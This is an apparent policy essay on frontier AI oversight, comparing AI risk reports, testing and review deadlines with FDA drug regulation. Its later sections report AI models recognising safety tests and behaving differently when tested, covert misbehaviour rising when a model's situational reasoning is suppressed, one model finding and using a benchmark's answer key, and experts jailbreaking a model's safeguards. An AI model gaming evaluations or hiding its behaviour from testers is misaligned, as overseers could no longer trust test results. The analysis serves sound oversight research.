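Most of the frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps, including a pause in development. This wording sets no deadline, so nobody can show that a company is late. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit, so it is unclear who in those companies would check whether the steps were taken. Stelling and colleagues scored written commitments rather than conduct, and a company with a vague framework may still monitor its models carefully.

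AI developers can also revise their own commitments, whereas a drug company needs the FDA's agreement to change the terms of a required trial. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had become weaker between versions of developers' frameworks without a clear justification. In October 2026, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticised Anthropic because the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy had dropped a commitment to slow down or stop if it could not show that the risk was acceptable, whatever its rivals did. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

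Calvin's second complaint is about Anthropic's "frontier compliance framework," which is separate from its main policy and, in his view, weaker. If California can enforce only that framework under SB 53, the promises in the main policy have no legal force there.

### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic has kept to its schedule of publishing a Risk Report every three to six months, with one in February 2026 and another on 14 August. The August report also disclosed that Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons did not run on conversations with its contractors until April 2026, though the company had first released models with these classifiers in May 2025 (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*).

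The gap lasted eleven months, and the February report came out before Anthropic closed it. Contractors are a much smaller group than the public, which limits the danger. But anyone who judged the risk during that time by assuming the classifiers covered every conversation would have been wrong.

METR reviewed parts of both reports. In May it judged the February report's evidence inadequate to show that the risk from automated AI research was very low. Among other faults, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR still agreed with the report's conclusion, because other evidence had since shown that Claude Opus 4.6 could not do such research by itself.

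In its August report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions, from "very low" to "low". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with "low" as a best guess in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which METR published on 20 October. Their main reason was that the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

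They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

A finding of low risk may still hold for the next model if it rests on good safeguards that also work on that model, but one that rests on limited ability weakens with every gain in ability. Anthropic released a new Opus about every two months in 2026. As models improve, the finding has to rest instead on the monitoring that METR found weak.

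The review was light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it or removed parts of it, but removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions.

METR had far more access for a second review in November, which covered the section on automated AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. To avoid helping rival developers, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that had been most informative for a companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't check most of what METR's conclusions rest on.

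Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the changes made since the February report to its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Such changes make it harder to compare one report with the next, whether they raise or lower the thresholds. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that this is a general problem, because companies don't make standardised safety claims that an auditor could cleanly confirm or refute.

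### The dispute over British testing

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body set up in 2023, tests leading models before release, but developers take part voluntarily. On 1 September 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 for approved partners without giving it to the institute first. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, says this had not happened with an Anthropic model before. Anthropic said in its announcement that only a set of American organisations could use the model, and that it was working with the US government to widen access.

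On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from the UK AI Security Institute until American officials had tested them. An official told Politico that the White House asked this "because they're American companies", and that the government wanted to secure its own systems before partners got the models. Neither company gave its own explanation. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to comment to Politico and OpenAI to Bloomberg.

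The White House reversed its request within three weeks. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported the reversal on 12 October, and Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed it that day. Asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

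Neither company broke a rule, because none applied. Testing before release is not strictly a duty after approval, but it has to be repeated for each new version, so a determination that relies on the institute's tests stays current only while the institute has access. Here, a request from another government was enough to interrupt that access, and British lobbying seems to have restored it.

### Which AI rules have a deadline, a penalty or an expiry date

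| Duty | Deadline | Penalty | Does permission lapse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US accelerated approval since 2022 | Completion date for the trial; progress reports every six months | Breach of federal law; withdrawal | No, the FDA has to act |
| EU conditional drug licence | Dates for the required studies | Loss of the licence | Yes, every year at first |
| EU Code, backed by the AI Act | Days for serious incidents; six months for some Model Reports | Up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No |
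| AI Act certificates for high-risk systems (rules postponed to 2027 and 2028) | Reassessment every four or five years | Fines on the same scale | Yes, but only where an outside body certifies |
| California, SB 53 | 15 days for most incidents; yearly framework review | Up to $1 million per violation | No |
| Anthropic's Risk Reports | Three to six months | None of their own | No |
| Testing by the UK institute | None | None | No |

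Of the fines discussed here, only Europe's are large enough to matter to a large AI company. Under SB 53, a $1 million fine is less than 0.2 per cent of a large developer's yearly revenue. Stelling and colleagues add that it is legally unclear what would count as a violation of a company's own framework. The EU Code's "reasonable amount of time" for updating a Model Report is similarly vague.

The federal government may be moving towards firmer duties. According to The Straits Times, President Trump's AI task force announced on 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving their models. But reporting an incident does not by itself oblige anyone to reconsider whether the model's risk is acceptable.

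Illinois's yearly audits, which start in 2028, will be the closest equivalent to the inspector general's work on drugs. The auditors could count the commitments that developers kept, missed or postponed, provided each developer's framework specifies what it will do and by when.

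## Whether reviewers can keep pace

A developer can keep all its promises and still release new versions faster than anyone can review them. The EU Code suggests four weeks of testing, which is a long time when the leading developers replace their main models about every two months. A regulator could try to catch up by hiring more reviewers and giving them deadlines, by judging the developer instead of each version, or by automating the tests. The FDA has tried deadlines for drug reviews and company-wide approval for medical software.

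### Fees and review clocks for drugs

From the 1970s to the 1990s, critics complained that the FDA took too long to approve drugs. Congress responded with the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, which charged drug companies fees that the agency could spend on more reviewers. In return, the agency agreed to finish nine out of ten reviews within a set time after a company submitted its application. The limit was six months for priority drugs and 12 months for standard ones, with the standard limit falling to ten months from 1997.

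If the FDA missed its review deadlines, it risked losing tens of millions of dollars in fees that paid its staff. A late review did not give the company permission to sell, so the deadlines put pressure only on the agency. Average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

Faster reviews may have missed safety problems. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. FDA officials disputed the study's data, and the three researchers defended their finding. Carpenter, who later co-wrote *An FDA for AI?*, returned to the question with other colleagues and more years of data.

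*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) first checks whether deadlines changed the timing of decisions. Under the 1992 law, a priority drug still under review was about 12 times as likely to win approval in its sixth month, the last before the deadline, as in its eighth. Drugs from before the law showed no such peak. When the deadline for standard drugs moved from 12 months to ten, their peak moved from the twelfth month to the tenth, which is strong evidence that the deadline caused the peak.

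They then followed 337 drugs approved from 1993 to 2007. Compared with the rest, drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a later boxed warning and 6.9 times the odds of a withdrawal for safety reasons. The withdrawal figure probably depends on only a few drugs, since withdrawals are rare.

Another possible explanation is that drugs with worrying trial results take longer to review and so are approved near the deadline. Carpenter and colleagues adjusted for the disease, the drug's novelty and the company's experience. They also compared these drugs with drugs approved at the same stage of review before 1992, and the pattern held. This makes it less likely that slower reviews of worrying drugs account for the whole pattern, but does not rule it out. They suspect that the rush most harms the last stage of a review, when officials settle the warnings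 on the label and the plan for managing risks.

Regulators also seem to rush when the law doesn't require it. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that drug approvals around the world surge in December, at the end of each month and before major national holidays. Drugs approved in these periods had more adverse effects, including deaths. In a Cato Institute publication of the same title, they propose spreading approvals more evenly or reviewing some of the drugs from busy periods again before final approval.

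Under the 30-day federal window for AI models and the proposed waiting periods, the developer can release the model when the time is up, so a reviewer who runs late loses the chance to object. An AI regulator could let models out on schedule and then re-examine any version whose review finished in the last few days of the window.

### What AI regulators can afford

The bodies that might do this work are small, and their resources don't match their powers. The European Commission's AI Office can demand access to a model and fine its developer. The Commission planned a staff of more than 140 when it set up the office in 2024, but many of them work on research funding and industrial policy. The UK's AI Security Institute had about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff in 2025, but it can test only what developers choose to share. The US AI Safety Institute, renamed the Center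 for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, had $10 million in 2024 and also relies on voluntary cooperation. These figures are only roughly comparable because they come from different years and cover different jobs.

More money would help the regulator keep up with the number of reviews. If ten developers each launched 12 models a year and each review took one team four weeks, the regulator would need about ten full-time teams. Fees could pay for them. A 1 per cent levy on the revenue of a developer earning $500 million, about the smallest that California's SB 53 treats as large, would raise $5 million, half of the American institute's 2024 budget. The regulator should keep that income even when it misses a deadline, because the threat of losing fees seems to have hurried the FDA.

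Hiring ten teams would not shorten any single review, however, so a newer version could still come out before a review ends. Extra staff can divide up some of the testing, but they can't speed up a study that has to follow people for a month.

### The FDA's attempt to certify software companies

In July 2017 the FDA began a pilot called Pre-Cert for companies that make medical software. Their products changed too often for the ordinary process, and the agency wanted to know whether it could review them faster if it had already examined the company. Nine companies took part, including Apple and Samsung.

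The FDA's *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022) describes a design in which officials would carry out an "excellence appraisal" of how a company developed, tested and maintained its software. They would look at measures such as complaints, defects, security and how often the company had to reverse a release. A company that did well would get a shorter review of each product and would give the FDA data on how its products performed in use.

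The agency tried this on old applications, then alongside ordinary reviews of new ones, and only the ordinary reviews counted. It ended the pilot in September 2022, mainly for legal reasons:

- The agency limited the pilot to nine companies because a federal law requires special approval to collect the same information from ten or more.
- It could use only the route for new types of device, so few products qualified. Any special requirements it set for one participant's device would also have applied to equivalent devices from companies outside the pilot.
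- It could not make participants provide anything that existing law did not already require.

The FDA concluded that it needed new powers from Congress. RAPS's *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report* mentions an expert who had warned about this from the start and felt vindicated.

The FDA also found in the pilot that appraising a company could not replace checks on clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices, and that these checks were especially valuable for riskier and newer ones. It could not yet identify even a group of low-risk devices for which an appraisal alone would be enough. But it thought appraisals could shorten individual reviews, because reviewers would not have to ask about the company's general methods each time.

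Reviewers who had not taken part in an appraisal found short summaries of it unhelpful because the summaries left them with more questions than answers. Either a full report or a bare statement that the company had passed worked better. The early appraisals also had no preset criteria, so their results were too vague for regulatory decisions. An AI regulator could avoid both mistakes, but a general-purpose model that can help with cyberattacks would still be a poor candidate for skipping a product review.

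### Regulating the developer instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose that the law should cover companies rather than models, for example any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They argue that a drug seldom becomes riskier after it ships because of something its maker does, whereas a failure inside a bank can suddenly make a safe financial product dangerous. An AI developer is more like a bank, because it keeps running and changing its product after the sale.

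Their approach avoids having to define what counts as a new model. A developer would report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it found in any system it was training, storing or selling. Between reports, it would disclose any major decision likely to bring a substantial gain in capability or a substantial risk of severe harm, whether it called the result a new model, an update or a new tool.

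Regulating the company would also cover dangers that model reviews miss, such as a stolen training method or an employee who sabotages safety systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn against rules that apply only once a developer has found a dangerous property in a model, because such rules would give developers a reason not to look.

Ball and Ramakrishnan answer two objections. The first is that a company might divide its spending among subsidiaries to stay below the threshold. They reply that banking and labour law already have ways to treat related companies as one. The second is that dangerous abilities might spread to smaller developers. They accept that their approach might then not be enough by itself, but think the largest developers would still need rules of their own.

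A more serious objection is that a sound company can still release a dangerous version. OpenAI's release process did not stop the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025. Suppose a developer releases ten updates a year and one in twenty is dangerous. If its release process catches 95 per cent of the dangerous ones, one gets out about every 40 years; if it catches 70 per cent, one gets out about every seven years. Examining companies is therefore worthwhile, but 20 developers with the better process would together release a dangerous version about every two years, and examining the companies would not reveal which version it was.

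Ball and Ramakrishnan's duty to disclose major decisions is meant to help here, though the company still has to judge whether a gain is "substantial". They acknowledge that capabilities and risks would still be hard to measure, but argue that regulators would at least stop arguing about where one model ends and another begins. They leave open how strict the rules should be, with options ranging from public reporting to the constant inspection that nuclear plants face. Developers' own promises are a weak basis for the lighter options. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the American advocacy group ARI, argues that each of the three leading developers has weakened or worked around its own safety commitments in the past two years.

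The US government is considering a self-regulatory organisation for AI, according to Lawfare. Its rules would legally bind all frontier developers, who could appeal to the supervising agency and then to a federal court. Critics expect the industry to capture such a body or the body's rules to stifle the industry. The Lawfare article proposes to address both dangers through the body's governance and its relationship with the supervising agency. Even if that worked, someone would still have to test new model versions.

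### Tests that a computer can rerun

A reviewer can send several thousand fixed questions to a new version overnight and have another AI model grade the answers. This works for harmful requests the model should refuse, known jailbreaks, and questions about dangerous biology. Coding and hacking exercises can also run automatically if a program can check whether the model succeeded.

Kaplan's test for changes in a model's tendencies takes few resources to run. Its 395 prompts cover whether a model tries to expand its own resources, whether it accepts being stopped or modified, and whether it refuses harmful requests. Most of the random variation came from the tested model rather than the AI grader, so adding questions improves the test more than using a better grader. The grader may be less capable than the model it grades. If it makes the same mistakes on the old and new versions, they cancel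 out in the comparison, unless the change is entirely of a kind the grader can't detect. Results need to be reported separately for each type of behaviour, because Kaplan found that a single overall score hid changes concentrated in one or two of them.

Developers and outside testers can't retest a new model version against criteria that nobody has written down. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* states that the Trump administration regularly prevents releases of frontier models based on unspecified criteria.

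Human uplift studies take much longer. They measure whether a model helps people do something dangerous that they could not otherwise do. Researchers recruit novices, give half of them the model and the other half only ordinary resources such as the internet, and compare how many complete a task, often a harmless stand-in for a step in making a weapon. Suppose 10 per cent succeed without the model, and the researchers want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise to 20 per cent. By the usual formula for comparing two rates, they need about 200 people in each group:

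n = 7.85 × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.80) ÷ 0.10² ≈ 196

The researchers have to recruit and supervise 400 people, and a laboratory task may take each of them days or weeks, so the developer might retire the tested version before the results are ready.

Open-ended probing by experts is also hard to automate, because each attempt depends on the result of the last. Amazon's researchers needed three days to get past Fable 5's safeguards, and a fixed list of known attacks would not have included a method nobody had found. But once experts find an attack, a computer can try it on every later version. AI models can also do some of the searching, though reviewers then have to know which faults the models tend to miss.

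A regulator could use the fast tests to decide when to repeat a slow study. It would run an uplift study on one version of a model and record that version's scores on automated biology tests. If later versions scored no higher, the study's result would probably still apply, and if one scored higher, the regulator would commission a new study. The scores would be a less reliable guide if a later version became better at explaining laboratory work to beginners without knowing any more biology.

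### Models that recognise a test

Automated tests also become less reliable when a model recognises them. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to classify 746 transcripts as either safety and ability tests or real conversations and coding sessions.

They scored the answers by the chance that a model would rate a random test as more test-like than a random piece of real use. Guessing would give 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of three companies did best:

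| Developer | Scores, from oldest model to newest |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.76, 0.88, 0.89 |
| OpenAI | 0.78, 0.80, 0.83 |
| Google | 0.76, 0.87 |

Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper limit on what a model would notice without being asked. Their real conversations came from public collections, which may not resemble any one company's traffic. They also found that the style of the model that wrote a transcript affected how test-like it seemed, which can change how models rank. The newest models in the study, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, already had successors when the study appeared.

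Companies can also look for signs inside a model that it recognises a test. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding of such signs in about 26 per cent of problems from one coding test, but in fewer than 1 per cent of real conversations that users had agreed to share. Models often don't mention that they recognise a test. In *Evaluation Awareness*, hugobowne's summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports that 6.5 per cent of the model's turns showed only internal signs, while the model mentioned a test in about 1 per cent.

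Newer models mention being tested more often. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 did so significantly more often than earlier models. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-6 Astra showed awareness of being tested in 41.1 per cent of samples at high reasoning effort, according to Forkast. These findings come from different tests and methods, so they don't form a single trend.

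It is less clear how much this changes behaviour. Anthropic saw only modest effects in Sonnet 5. Kaplan found that the questions that looked most like tests revealed changes in his models as well as the other questions did, though his models were small. But Vishwarupe and colleagues describe work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which suppressing a model's reasoning about its situation increased its covert misbehaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, argues that a safety claim based on a test can mislead unless it specifies what kind of awareness the researchers measured.

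For repeated tests, the danger is that recognition changes from one version to the next. Let w be the share of test questions that a model recognises, s its rate of bad behaviour on those, and q its rate on questions it takes for real use. The measured rate is then

w × s + (1 − w) × q

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 per cent of the tests it recognises, and in 10 per cent of both real use and the tests it doesn't recognise. If it recognises 20 per cent of the tests, the measured rate is 8.2 per cent. The next version recognises 60 per cent of the tests, and the 10 per cent rate rises to 15 per cent. The measured rate falls to 6.6 per cent, although real misbehaviour has risen by half. A grader's mistakes cancel when a reviewer compares two versions, but this error doesn't, because the newer version recognises more tests.

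Some tests have already become unusable because models recognize them. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation for withholding full results on whether Claude Haiku 4.5 would blackmail, murder or frame people in fictional scenarios. The suite contained many variants of only three scenarios, and the model often remarked that it was being tested. Kaplan mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment for a similar reason. Recognition can also make scores on ability tests unreliable. In March 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.6 had identified the web-research test it was taking, found the answer key and used it.

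One way for developers to get round this is to take a real conversation, remove the model's last reply and have the new version write another. Li and colleagues found that traces of the model that wrote the earlier replies remained, so the new version may still detect something unusual. Outsiders also have few recent conversations to work with. Vishwarupe and colleagues suggest giving the model the same task in two forms, one resembling a test and the other ordinary use, and reporting how the results differ. This needs only ordinary access to the model, but the ordinary-use form has to be convincing.

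### What could be refreshed with every update

Vishwarupe and colleagues point out that if a model does something dangerous in a test, the finding that it can do so stands whether or not it recognised the test. But if it did recognise the test, a finding that it rarely does something is weaker, and a finding that it stays below a safe limit may be false. In their example, a model schemes in 5 per cent of tests, under a limit of 10 per cent, but in 25 per cent of real use. Quick tests are therefore better for reopening a determination than for renewing one.

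| Determination | What a reviewer would rerun | Could it follow every update? |
|---|---|---|
| The filters still block known dangerous requests and jailbreaks | A secret set of requests, sent through the product itself | Yes, within hours |
| The model is no better at hacking than the last fully reviewed version | Automated exercises, with checks for deliberate underperformance | Mostly; a high score is firmer evidence than a low one |
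| The model rarely gives dangerous medical advice | A few thousand varied questions, some copied from real use | Yes for common failures, if recognition has not risen |
| The model does not help novices make a biological weapon | An uplift study | Only through related automated scores, until they rise |
| The model will not deceive or sabotage its developer | Expert investigation, internal measurements and incident records | No |
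| The model causes no rare or slow harms | Records of real use | No, because each version may be gone too soon |
| The developer's release process is sound | An audit of the company | It doesn't need to, unless the process changes |

Filters are the easiest to recheck. A classifier that judges each message by its content should respond to a tester's message as it would to a criminal's, provided the test messages are realistic. A reviewer could therefore have rechecked Fable 5's biology classifier on the day Anthropic loosened it.

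Findings about a model's intentions are the hardest to update. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic said it raised its alignment risk rating from "very low" to "low" because of uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests, not because routine scores fell. Six days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added a warning to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

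METR's agreement with Anthropic's August report rested mainly on the models' limited abilities, which a reviewer can retest with every update. But no quick check reliably measures how a more capable model behaves when it doesn't detect a test.
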